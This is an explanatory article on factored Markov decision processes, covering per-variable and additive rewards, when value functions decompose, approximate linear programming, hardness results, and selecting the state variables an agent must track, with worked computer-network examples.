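# Rewards over chosen state variables in factored Markov decision processes: how per-variable objectives work and where they fail

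## What is a factored Markov decision process?

A factored Markov decision process is a mathematical model of decision-making over time that describes the state of the world with a set of variables, such as where a robot is, whether a door is open, and whether a machine is running. Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) use it for problems with far too many states to enumerate. A designer can base the agent's reward on individual variables and leave others out. Such rewards are easy to write and often help with planning. They fail mostly when the variables strongly influence one another or when the reward omits a variable that matters.

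### States, actions and value

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function $P(x' \mid x, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves to state $x'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The reward $R(x,a)$ is the number the agent receives at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward that arrives $t$ steps later a weight of $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite over an endless future. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next state.

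Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999, that whether this assumption holds depends on what the modeller puts into the state. What the reward can express also depends on the state. Their running example is an office robot that fetches coffee and delivers mail. If the state records only whether mail is waiting, a reward defined on that state cannot penalise mail for waiting more than ten minutes. The modeller has to add the waiting time to the state, which makes the model larger.

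*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2003) uses a simpler example. A system administrator looks after a network of $m$ computers, each of which either works or has failed. At each step, the administrator chooses one of $m+1$ actions, rebooting one machine or doing nothing, and receives a reward for each working machine. Any machine may fail on its own, but it fails much more often when a neighbour is down.

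A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. In the network it tells the administrator which machine to reboot for each pattern of working and failed machines. Its value function is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\right]$$

The Q-function is the same quantity with the first action left open. The agent takes some action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

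$$Q_\pi(x,a) = R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V_\pi(x')$$

An agent needs Q-values to improve its policy. Policy iteration, a standard planning method, starts from any policy, computes its value function, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The final policy is optimal.

### Counting states

All of this is straightforward while the states fit in a table. A state variable is one component of the state, and the network has one for each machine, with $X_i$ equal to 1 if machine $i$ works and 0 if it has failed. With $n$ such binary variables there are $2^n$ states, which means 16 states for four machines, 1,024 for ten and over a trillion for forty. Guestrin and colleagues thought it infeasible even to write down a value function for more than about ten machines. Each further machine doubles the table, so although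 that limit seems pessimistic, a higher one would help little. The transition function is even larger, with $2^n \times 2^n$ entries for each action.

What rescues the modeller is that a variable usually depends directly on only a few others. A dynamic Bayesian network records which ones. It is a graph in two layers, with one node for each variable now and one for each variable at the next step. An arrow from $X_j$ to $X_i'$ means that the present value of variable $j$ directly affects the next value of variable $i$, and the variables with arrows into $X_i'$ are its parents. Each $X_i'$ comes with a small table of probabilities, one row for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries, one per variable, gives the full transition probability:

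$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\left(x_i' \mid x[\mathrm{Pa}_i],\, a\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ is the set of parents of variable $i$, and $x[\mathrm{Pa}_i]$ is the part of the state $x$ that lists their values.

The dependency graph shows which variables and which actions directly influence each variable at the next step. One can draw a separate graph for each action, as Guestrin and colleagues do, or a single graph with the action as an extra parent. A single graph can show more dependencies than exist under any one action. For example, if $Y$ depends on $X$ only under one action and on $Z$ only under another, the single graph has arrows to $Y$ from both $X$ and $Z$.

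Take four machines in a one-way ring, so that machine 1 affects machine 2, machine 2 affects machine 3, and so on round to machine 1. The parents of each machine are then itself and the machine before it. Guestrin and colleagues give these probabilities that machine $i$ works at the next step:

| Machine $i$ now | Machine before it | No reboot of $i$ | Reboot of $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.95 | 1 |
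| works | failed | 0.475 | 1 |
| failed | works | 0.0475 | 1 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 | 1 |

Each value in the middle column starts at 0.95, is halved if the neighbour is down, and is divided by 20 if the machine itself is down.

Suppose machine 2 has failed and the other three work. If the administrator does nothing, machines 1 to 4 work at the next step with probabilities 0.95, 0.0475, 0.475 and 0.95. The chance that all four work is the product, about 2%. Rebooting machine 2 makes it certain to work at the next step, which raises the product to about 43%. Machine 3 is then the least likely to work, because its neighbour, machine 2, was down when the step began.

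The factored form describes the do-nothing action here with 16 numbers, four for each machine, while the full table has 256 entries. For a ring of forty machines, the factored form needs 160 numbers and the full table roughly $10^{24}$. In general, $n$ binary variables with at most $k$ parents each need no more than $n2^k$ probabilities per action. The size of the reduction depends on the arrows, as the office robot shows. Its state has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, which makes 400 states and 160,000 transition entries for the action of moving counterclockwise. Boutilier and colleagues need only 66 numbers for this action, but they call the case extreme because none of the six variables affects any other. If the robot also delivers coffee along the way, location and coffee interact and the count rises to 118.

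### What the product leaves out

The product formula assumes that, given the present state and the action, each variable takes its next value independently of the others. This assumption fails in one version of the office example, where the robot may spill its coffee while moving and, if it does, may drop the mail as well. The two losses are then dependent even when the present state and action are known. The modeller can add an arrow between the two variables within the same step or merge them into one compound variable, but both repairs make the tables bigger, in the worst case as large as the table that the factored model was supposed to replace. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exact factorisation rarely holds in practice, and recent theory works with transitions that are only close to a product.

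Someone also has to choose the variables. *STACHE* (2025), a paper on explaining what trained agents do, notes that there is often more than one sensible way to divide the same state into variables, and that the division determines what counts as an elementary change. In the network, one could keep $X_1$ but replace $X_2$ with a variable that records whether machines 1 and 2 are in the same condition, without losing any information. Repairing machine 1 while machine 2 stays the same would then change two variables instead of one. The meaning of any objective of the form "change this variable and leave the rest alone" therefore depends on the choice of variables.

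Papers also differ in what they require of a "factored" process. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) requires both the transitions and the reward to split into small pieces. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), on learning state variables from images, requires this only of the transitions. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) requires only that the state be a list of variables, so a board game qualifies if its state is written as a list of locations and piece types. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) uses a similarly loose definition, though its method relies on the variables having few dependencies in practice. Under the loose definition, every variable may have every other variable as a parent, and then the savings described above disappear.

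### Scope and additive reward

The scope of a function is the set of variables it depends on. A function with scope $X_3$ gives the same number for any two states that agree on machine 3. A function with a small scope takes little memory to store. As *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) explains, a function of $|Z|$ variables that each have $n$ possible values can take at most $n^{|Z|}$ different values, however many other variables the state contains.

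An additive reward is a sum of terms, each with its own scope $Z_j$:

$$R(x) = \sum_{j} R_j\left(x[Z_j]\right)$$

In the network, each machine has its own reward term. If each working machine adds 1 to the reward, the term is $R_i(x_i) = x_i$ and the total reward is the number of working machines. A term may also depend on the action, as a penalty for each reboot would. The version of the model in *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011) allows terms that depend on the action.

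A scope can contain more than one variable. Boutilier and colleagues suggest a reward for the office robot with penalties of 3 for an unfilled coffee request, 2 for undelivered mail, and up to 4 for an untidy laboratory. The mail term has two variables in its scope because mail counts as undelivered both when it is in the mailbox and when the robot is carrying it. This reward can be stored in three tables with eleven entries in total, instead of a list of 400 rewards.

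A designer who writes a reward as a sum is claiming that each term should contribute the same amount whatever the values of the others. Suppose that machines 1 and 2 hold copies of the same files, and that the owner gains 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if both are down. No sum $f(x_1) + g(x_2)$ can express this reward. If the sum is 0 when both machines are down and 1 when only one works, whichever one it is, then it must be 2 when both work, but the owner gains only 1. The designer needs a term whose scope contains both machines.

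### Where the model came from

Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, provided networks for representing how facts persist or change over time. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (1995), in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, used such networks to represent MDPs and gave an algorithm for building optimal policies without listing the states. They later developed the approach in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*. The 1999 survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks connected this work to operations research, where analysts often pruned the state space by hand. It also traced additive rewards to multiattribute utility theory, the part of decision analysis that deals with trade-offs between several goods.

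Designers have kept to rewards of small scope mostly for practical reasons. A separate reward for each machine is easy to state and check. Some planning algorithms also depend on small scopes, and Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. Many tasks also concern only one or a few variables, as Hu and colleagues observe, such as changing the state of one object and not the others. However, Koller and Parr (2013) warn in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, which dates from 2000, that the value function usually does not split in the same way as the reward.

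### Full sums, partial rewards and separate objectives

People speak of "per-variable rewards" for three different arrangements, and the network shows how far apart they are.

**A sum over all variables.** The reward $R(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ gives one agent a single objective that counts every machine. When machine 2 is down, rebooting it brings the expected number of working machines at the next step to about 3.4, compared with about 2.9 for rebooting machine 3, so an agent that looks one step ahead reboots machine 2. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) covers, among other cases, an agent that observes each term separately as well as the total. The separate terms give it more to learn from, but it is still a single agent that maximises the sum.

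**A reward that depends on only some variables.** Let the reward be $R(x) = x_3$. There is still one agent with one objective, and the reward is still additive, with a single term. Rebooting machine 3 at every step is now optimal. By the table above, machine 3 then never fails, so the agent always collects the highest possible reward, but it never reboots the other three machines. Machine 4 ends up running only about 49% of the time, even though its neighbour always works. If the owner also cares about the other machines, this reward is what Colaço Carr and colleagues call an underspecified goal, one that is explicit about some of the variables although changes to the rest should still be small.

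**Several agents or skills with one variable each.** If four administrators each manage one machine and are rewarded only for that machine, their rewards add up to the full sum, but no administrator is maximising that sum. Each would like to reboot their own machine at every step, but the network allows only one reboot per step, so another rule must decide who acts. Skills, which are reusable policies that run for a limited time, also need such a rule when each is trained with a reward on its own variable. In the methods of Hu and colleagues and of Colaço Carr and colleagues, a second policy learns from the reward of the actual task and chooses which skills to run.

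## Does a reward that splits by variable give a value that splits by variable?

A reward that splits by variable gives a value that splits only in part. When the reward is a sum of terms, the value function of any fixed policy is also a sum, with one part for each reward term. But each part can depend on many variables that do not appear in its reward term. The optimal policy may not split at all, because the best action for one variable can depend on the state of all the others.

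### One value for each reward term

To see why the value of a fixed policy is a sum, put an additive reward into the definition of the value function and swap the order of the sums:

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_j R_j(x_t[Z_j]) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\right] = \sum_j \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_j(x_t[Z_j]) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\right] = \sum_j V_\pi^j(x)$$

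Under a fixed policy, a reward that is a sum gives a value that is a sum, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities are correlated. Machines in the network may fail together, but the total value is still the sum of the values of the individual machines' rewards. Koller and Parr write the value function as a vector with one entry per state, which satisfies $V_\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Therefore $V_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, which is linear in the reward.

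The label $j$ on $V_\pi^j$ identifies only the reward term the value comes from. The value can also depend on variables that don't appear in that term, through the policy or the dynamics.

The policy alone can make the value of one variable's reward depend on another variable, even when neither variable affects the other. Suppose an administrator looks after two unconnected machines and can reboot one per step. A working machine never fails, and a failed one stays down until the administrator reboots it. Each working machine gives a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so a machine that works now is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. When both machines are down, the administrator always starts with machine 1. If only machine 2 is down, it works from the next step and its reward is worth 9. If both are down, machine 2 waits one step longer and its reward is worth 8.1.

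This policy is optimal, and the optimal value does not split by machine. It is 20 when both machines work, 19 when one does, and 17.1 when neither does. If the value were a sum $f(x_1) + g(x_2)$, the values of the two states with one working machine would add up to the same total as the values of the other two states, but the totals are 38 and 37.1. No optimal policy has a separate rule for each machine either, since "reboot this machine if it is down" would require two reboots when both are down.

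If the administrator could reboot both machines in one step, the value with both down would rise to 18 and the split would be exact. In general, the optimal value splits when each variable has its own part of the action, which the agent can choose freely whatever it chooses for the rest, and when the next value and the reward of each variable depend only on that variable and its part of the action. The optimal value then satisfies

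$$V^*(x) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \sum_i \Big[R_i(x_i,a_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V_i^*(x_i')\Big] = \sum_i \max_{a_i} \Big[R_i(x_i,a_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V_i^*(x_i')\Big]$$

The maximum moves inside the sum because each $a_i$ appears in only one bracket. When the terms share an action, the maximum cannot move inside, and adding up the best value for each reward term gives only an upper bound, such as 18 when the true optimal value is 17.1. The conditions for an exact split are demanding because they describe $n$ separate problems running side by side.

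### How the scope spreads

The dynamics can widen the scope even when there are no decisions to make. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be binary variables. Suppose $x$ and $z$ never change, the next value of $y$ is 1 exactly when both $x$ and $z$ are 1, and the reward is $10y$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent collects $10y$ now and, if $x$ and $z$ are both 1, another 10 at every later step. Those later rewards are worth $10 \times 0.9/(1-0.9) = 90$, so

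$$V(x,y,z) = 10y + 90xz$$

The reward depends only on $y$, but the value contains the product of $x$ and $z$. That product is not a sum of a function of $x$, a function of $y$ and a function of $z$.

In the ring of four machines, the scope grows by one machine per step. If the reward is $x_3$ and the administrator does nothing, the chance that machine 3 works one step from now depends on machines 2 and 3. Two steps ahead it also depends on machine 1, and three steps ahead it depends on all four. Koller and Parr, crediting their earlier 1999 paper, state the general rule that the value function eventually depends on every variable that influences a reward, even indirectly, and usually in no orderly way. Guestrin (2003), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments*, similarly observes of the dynamics that all the variables usually become correlated in the long run.

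A value that depends on all the variables can still be simple. Guestrin and colleagues use a test problem with $n$ switches in which action $k$ turns switch $k$ on and every later switch off. The agent earns 1 per step while all the switches are on. The best plan is to turn them on in order. The optimal value depends only on how many switches are on before the first one that is off, so it takes just $n+1$ different values and fits in a short decision tree. But it cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one switch. A planner that uses only sums will therefore miss other kinds of simple structure.

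### An exact split between variables that interact

The value can also split exactly when the variables interact. *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and Gordon, 2013; first published in 2002) gives an example with two binary state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two binary action variables, $a$ and $b$. The next value of $x$ equals the agent's choice of $a$. The next value of $y$ is 1 only if the agent chooses $b = 1$ and $x$ is 1 now. The reward is $10y - 3x$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. One could think of $x$ as a machine that costs 3 per step to run, and of $y$ as a product worth 10 that can be made only if the machine was running one step earlier.

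The best policy is to choose $a = b = 1$ in every state. Its values follow by working backwards from the state in which both variables are 1:

| State $xy$ | Reward now | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 11 | $7/(1-0.9) = 70$ |
| 10 | −3 | 11 | $-3 + 0.9 \times 70 = 60$ |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | $10 + 0.9 \times 60 = 64$ |
| 00 | 0 | 10 | $0 + 0.9 \times 60 = 54$ |

We can check that the policy is optimal by changing the action for one step and then following the policy again. Choosing $a = 0$ lowers the value by 5.4 in every state. Choosing $b = 0$ lowers it by 9 when $x = 1$ and makes no difference when $x = 0$. Since no one-step change raises the value, policy iteration would stop here.

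These four values split exactly into $V_1(x) + V_2(y)$, with $V_1 = (54, 60)$ for $x = 0$ and $1$, and $V_2 = (0, 10)$ for $y = 0$ and $1$. The current value of $y$ has no effect on the future, so $y = 1$ adds only its immediate reward of 10. Having $x = 1$ lowers the immediate reward by 3 but makes it possible to earn 10 at the next step, which is worth 9 now, so the net gain is 6.

This split by variable differs from the split by reward term. Under the same policy, the term $-3x$ has value $-27 - 3x$, and the term $10y$ has value $81 + 9x + 10y$. The second value depends on both variables, but the total still separates because $x$ and $y$ are never multiplied together. If $y$ also needed a third variable $z$ to be 1, and $z$ never changed, the value would again contain a product of $x$ and $z$.

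If the agent receives only the part of the reward that concerns $x$, which is $-3x$, its best policy is to choose $a = 0$ forever. From state 00, this policy keeps $x$ at 0 and scores 0, the highest score this reward allows. But $y$ also stays at 0, so the agent earns 0 of the full reward, while the optimal policy earns 54. The reward $-3x$ omits the 9 that $x = 1$ contributes through $y$. Guestrin and Gordon add this amount to the reward for $x$, and their planners find it by exchanging messages.

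An agent with the reward $10y$ does better, at least with these numbers. It keeps $x = 1$ because $y$ requires it, and so follows the optimal policy even though its reward omits the running cost. But if that cost rises from 3 to 12, the same behaviour earns $-27$ from state 00, while leaving the machine off would earn 0. The behaviour is worthwhile only while the cost is below 9, and the agent cannot tell from the reward $10y$ whether that condition holds.

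### Fitting a sum to a value that does not split

When the exact value function is too large to store, a planner can look for a sum that comes close. Koller and Parr proposed the factored linear value function for this purpose:

$$\hat V(x) = \sum_k w_k\, h_k(x[C_k])$$

The $h_k$ are basis functions, each with a small scope $C_k$. The designer chooses them in advance, and the algorithm finds the weights $w_k$. For the computer network, a simple choice is one constant function plus one function per machine that equals 1 when the machine works. Forty machines then need only 41 weights.

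Linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, is one way to find the weights. The exact version treats the value of every state as an unknown. It minimises a weighted average of these values, subject to one constraint for each state and action:

$$V(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V(x')$$

Any function that satisfies all the constraints is at least as large as the optimal value in every state, and the smallest such function is the optimal value itself. Approximate linear programming replaces $V$ with $\hat V$, which leaves only the 41 weights unknown but does not reduce the number of constraints. With 41 actions and $2^{40}$ states, there are about 45 trillion constraints.

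Guestrin and colleagues found a way to impose all of these constraints without listing them. The expected next value of a basis function depends only on the parents of the variables in its scope. For machine 3 in the ring, these are machines 2 and 3. Each constraint therefore requires a sum of small-scope functions to be at most zero. For a given action, the constraints all hold exactly when the largest value of this sum over all states is at most zero.

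Variable elimination finds such a maximum one variable at a time. Suppose the sum is

$$p(x_1,x_2) + q(x_2,x_4) + r(x_4,x_3) + s(x_3,x_1)$$

Only $q$ and $r$ contain $x_4$. For each combination of $x_2$ and $x_3$, we find the best choice of $x_4$ and record the result in a new table. This eliminates $x_4$, and the same step then removes $x_3$ and the remaining variables. For binary variables, the whole procedure takes 23 arithmetic operations, compared with 63 for trying all sixteen states. Guestrin and colleagues turn each step into a few linear constraints with some extra unknowns, and prove that the new constraints are equivalent to the full set.

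For a ring of four machines, the new program is larger than the old one, with 149 unknowns and 204 constraints instead of 5 and 80. It is smaller on bigger networks because its size grows with $n^2$ rather than $n2^n$. How fast it grows depends on the largest table that elimination creates, and therefore on how densely the variables are connected. In a network where every machine influences a central one, the tables cover all the machines, and the running time grew exponentially. Using the fact that the central machine receives a message from only one neighbour per step reduced this growth to polynomial.

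For densely connected problems, *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs* (Kveton and Hauskrecht, 2012) breaks each constraint into several smaller ones that together imply it. This rules out some acceptable solutions and can make the fit worse, but it makes the program small enough to solve. The paper applies the method to a problem with more than $2^{100}$ states. Instead of using linear programming, *Factored Value Iteration Converges* repeatedly updates the value at a sample of states and refits the weights, with a fitting step designed so that errors cannot grow from one round to the next.

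None of these methods can repair a poor choice of basis functions. As Deng, Devic and Juba (2022), in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*, point out, approximate linear programming gives the exact optimal value only if some choice of weights can express it. In Guestrin and Gordon's problem, functions of $x$ alone and $y$ alone are enough. They are not enough for $V = 10y + 90xz$. With single-variable basis functions and equal weight on all eight states, one solution of the linear program is

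$$\hat V = 10y + 45x + 45z$$

This estimate is right when $x$ and $z$ are equal. When only one of them is 1, it is 45 too high, because it gives half the credit for a condition that has no value unless both are 1. The average error over the eight states is 22.5. Kveton and Hauskrecht cite a guarantee by de Farias and Van Roy that the average error is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest worst-case error that any weights could achieve. Here the smallest worst-case error is also 22.5, so the bound is 450. Adding the single basis function $xz$ removes the error completely, but a designer has to know that this product matters. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* says there are no general guidelines for automating the choice of basis functions.

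### Errors in value and errors in policy

A poor estimate of value does less harm if it still ranks the actions correctly. Guestrin and colleagues measured both kinds of error on computer networks of various shapes, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The figures below come from approximate policy iteration, which fits the weights to one policy at a time to keep the largest error small.

| Network | Basis functions | Error in value | Loss from the policy |
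|---|---|---|---|
| Star, one server and up to 6 clients | single machines | 12% | none |
| One-way ring, 8 machines | neighbouring pairs | about 10% | 6% |

On the same ring, Koller and Parr's earlier method, which minimises squared error, had a value error of 12% and a policy loss of 9%. Approximate linear programming was much faster than policy iteration, but its policies were slightly worse for some network sizes when both used single-machine basis functions. When it used basis functions that each covered three consecutive machines, it produced better policies than policy iteration did with single-machine functions, and still took less time.

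These results are encouraging, but they come from small networks, because the authors could compute the true optimal value only for up to ten machines. For larger networks, including those with more than $10^{40}$ states, they relied on a bound calculated from how far the fitted values were from satisfying the one-step equation for value. The bound grew slowly with network size. They also chose problems in which they expected strong interactions to be sparse, so the tests provide little evidence about tightly coupled systems. Some of the policies do look sensible. In a network with a ring and a central server, the policy was to repair the server first if it was faulty, and otherwise any other faulty machine.

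Koller and Parr show how a fit that looks good can give a bad policy. States 0 to 3 lie in a row. The agent can move left or right, each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, and the two middle states each give a reward of 1. The best policy is to head for the middle from both ends. Suppose policy iteration starts with "always go right" and approximates the value function by a parabola, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. State 3 gets 89% of the weight and state 0 about 0.1%. The fitted parabola then wrongly ranks state 0 above state 1, and the next policy is "always go left". The next round produces the mirror-image error, so the algorithm alternates between the two policies forever. With equal weights, it finds the optimal policy in two rounds.

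To compare actions, an agent therefore needs reasonable values for states that its current policy seldom reaches. Sums of small-scope terms can also be inaccurate in these states, because an error in a rarely visited combination of variables adds little to the average error.

### Why a narrow reward can still be hard

Approximation is unavoidable in general. Deng and colleagues cite results from 2000 and 2001 showing that planning is intractable even for a single factored MDP. Their own algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only if the optimal value is a weighted sum of small-scope basis functions that the designer already knows, and variable elimination on those functions takes little computation. Some complicated worlds meet these conditions, such as their example of a grid in which the agent is penalized for colliding with randomly moving objects. If the agent can always avoid collisions,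 the optimal value is zero everywhere, however complicated the objects' motion.

Allender, Arora and colleagues prove in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that some factored MDPs have no good policy that is short to write down, if a standard assumption of complexity theory holds. More computing time would not help find a short policy for these MDPs, because none exists. Many other hard problems do have short answers. For example, it may be hard to colour a map with three colours, but the finished colouring is just a list of regions and their colours.

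The assumption is that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. P/poly is the class solvable by polynomial-size Boolean circuits, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length. Under this assumption, there is a family of factored MDPs in which, for infinitely many sizes, no polynomial-size circuit can compute a near-optimal policy. This holds even if "near-optimal" only means earning a fraction 1/p of the best achievable reward, where p is any fixed polynomial in the size of the MDP. Circuits can imitate all the usual ways of storing a policy, including neural networks, so changing the format would not help.

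The proof turns a conversation between two parties into an MDP. A verifier with limited computing time and random coin flips questions a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Every problem in PSPACE has such a conversation, in which a good prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim but almost never of a false one. The state variables of the MDP are the bits of the verifier's memory, and each bit depends on only a constant number of others. The agent plays the prover, choosing one bit at a time, and receives a reward only if the verifier accepts. A small circuit for a good policy could replace the prover, so small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE, which contradicts the assumption.

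A compact value function would lead to the same contradiction, because an agent could use the values to choose its action with a short calculation. The calculation is short because each step of this MDP has at most two possible outcomes.

All this concerns a specially constructed family, so a particular network of computers may still have a simple policy. But Allender and colleagues note that one can choose the family so that every small policy does badly in a non-negligible fraction of states.

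*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) proves its result without any unproved assumption, but rules out only constant-depth circuits. In its simplest example, the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all the bits are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so the agent can reach the all-zero state exactly when that number is even. The optimal value is therefore positive when the number of 1s is even and zero when it is odd. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute the transitions and the reward, but they cannot compute whether the number of 1s is even, so they cannot compute the value.

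This value function also can't be written as a sum of terms that each ignore at least one bit. Any such term has the same total over the even states as over the odd ones, because flipping the ignored bit pairs each even state with an odd state where the term has the same value. A sum of these terms therefore has equal totals too, but the optimal value function's total is positive over the even states and zero over the odd ones. Zhu and colleagues also trained neural networks on robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator and found the transitions and rewards consistently easier to approximate than the optimal Q-function.

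The reward in the bit-flipping example depends on every bit, but the difficulty can also arise when the reward depends on a single state variable. In the construction by Allender and colleagues, that variable is the bit that records whether the verifier has accepted.

A designer can do the same with any goal by adding a "goal reached" variable. Suppose the owner of forty machines gets paid only when all of them work at the same time. This reward has forty variables in its scope. The designer can replace it with a reward equal to a new variable $G$, which becomes 1 when all forty machines work. If $G$ had forty parents, its table would need over a trillion rows, but the designer can avoid this with intermediate variables that each combine two others, arranged like a knockout tournament. This takes about forty extra variables, none with more than two parents, and $G$ then reflects the condition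 of the machines six steps earlier. The reward now has a scope of one variable, but the agent still has to get all forty machines working at once. The size of a reward's scope is therefore a poor guide to how hard the planning will be. To judge that, one also has to follow the arrows of the dependency graph back from the rewarded variable. In favourable cases they lead to only a few other variables, and the agent can ignore the rest.

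## Which other variables must the agent track?

An agent whose reward depends on a few variables must also track every variable that influences those few, directly or through others. A search of the dependency graph finds them. It starts with the variables in the reward's scope, adds their parents under every action, then adds the parents of those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Each variable can be added only once, so with $n$ variables the search ends after at most $n$ rounds, which is very little work compared with the planning that follows.

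### Searching backwards from the reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while a water tank is full. The state has four yes-or-no variables, and the agent can only open or close the tank's valve.

| Variable | What influences its next value |
|---|---|
| Tank is full | tank, valve |
| Valve is open | valve, the agent's action |
| River is high | river, rain |
| It is raining | rain |

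If the tank fills from the mains, the search starts with the tank, adds the valve and stops, so the agent can plan with four states instead of sixteen. If the tank fills from the river instead, the graph gains only one arrow, from the river to the tank. But the search now also adds the river in the first round and the rain in the second, so the agent has to track all four variables.

Boutilier and colleagues describe this procedure for their office robot. If the reward concerns only the coffee request, the robot needs to track the request, its own location and whether it is carrying coffee. That leaves 20 of the original 400 states. A designer short of time can start from only the most important reward variables. The resulting policy is approximate, but the designer can bound the loss in advance.

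The arrows from one step to the next may not show every variable the agent must track. The search must also follow any arrows between variables within the same step. A variable that limits the agent's actions belongs on the list too, even if it is not a parent of any other variable. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (El Shar and Jiang, 2023) studies problems such as electric-vehicle charging, where the number of available stations limits the agent's combined actions.

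### The Necessary Feature Lemma

Guo and Brunskill (2017), in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, prove that the agent can ignore the remaining variables when it chooses actions. They call a set of variables necessary if it contains all the parents of the reward and all the parents of its own members. The backward search produces such a set. By their Necessary Feature Lemma, Q-values depend only on the necessary variables and are unaffected by the dynamics of the others.

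The proof is by induction on the number of steps left, $T$. Write the state as $x = (z, y)$, where $z$ lists the necessary variables and $y$ the rest. With no steps left, every Q-value is 0, so the claim holds. Now assume that it holds with $T$ steps left. With one more step,

$$Q(x,a,T+1) = R(z,a) + \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(z',a',T) \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x,a)$$

The reward depends only on $z$. For a given action $a$, the probability of each $z'$ also depends only on $z$, because $z$ contains all the relevant parents. The last sum adds the probabilities of every possible outcome for the unnecessary variables, so it equals 1 and drops out. The remaining expression depends only on $z$ and $a$.

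Guo and Brunskill state the lemma for any policy, but their proof assumes that the agent takes the best action at every later step, so it covers only optimal behaviour. For a fixed policy, the result holds only if the policy also ignores $y$. A policy that reacts to a variable can make the value depend on that variable, as happened with the two unconnected machines.

### Learning which variables matter

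Tracking fewer variables helps even more when the agent has to learn the dynamics from experience. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) gives bounds in which the number of samples grows with the sizes of the individual probability tables. Variables with many parents have the largest tables, so dropping them saves the most samples. In Guo and Brunskill's example of making tea, the agent may need only the water temperature, so it can avoid learning what may be a complicated model of the sky outside the window.

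The agent does not know the graph at the start. Guo and Brunskill's algorithm first assumes that every variable has one parent, then two, and so on. Under each assumption, it tries to visit many combinations of values. If it fails to reach one in the expected time, some part of its model must be wrong, so it tests each candidate set of parents against larger sets. It sets aside any variable that no set of the current size can explain, and reconsiders it when the assumed number of parents increases.

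The number of steps before the agent performs near-optimally grows roughly as $n^{4J}d^{8J}$, where $n$ is the total number of variables, $d$ is the number of values per variable, and $J$ is the largest number of parents that any necessary variable or reward term has. The parents of unnecessary variables do not affect the exponent, but the unnecessary variables themselves still count toward $n$. For $n = 40$ and $J = 2$, the factor $n^{4J}$ alone is over six trillion. The bound describes a rate of growth and is a poor guide to how many samples a real agent would need.

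It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, which is false wherever something can break permanently. The experiments are small. In a problem with one necessary variable and two unnecessary ones, a simplified version of the algorithm learned faster than one without feature selection. On a stock-trading problem where every variable matters, it did about as well as earlier methods.

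*Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) runs the backward search on recorded data. The method first selects the variables that help predict the reward, then adds those that help predict the next values of the variables already selected, and repeats the second step until there are no more to add. To limit false discoveries, it includes artificial variables that carry no extra information and checks how often it selects them.

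One test of the idea uses a simulated process with twenty variables. Variable 1 drives the reward, variable 2 drives variable 1, variables 3 to 11 each depend only on their own past, and the other nine are pure noise. Selecting only the variables that predict the reward finds variable 1 but misses variable 2. Selecting every variable that predicts the reward or any part of the next state finds variables 1 to 11. The backward search most often finds exactly variables 1 and 2.

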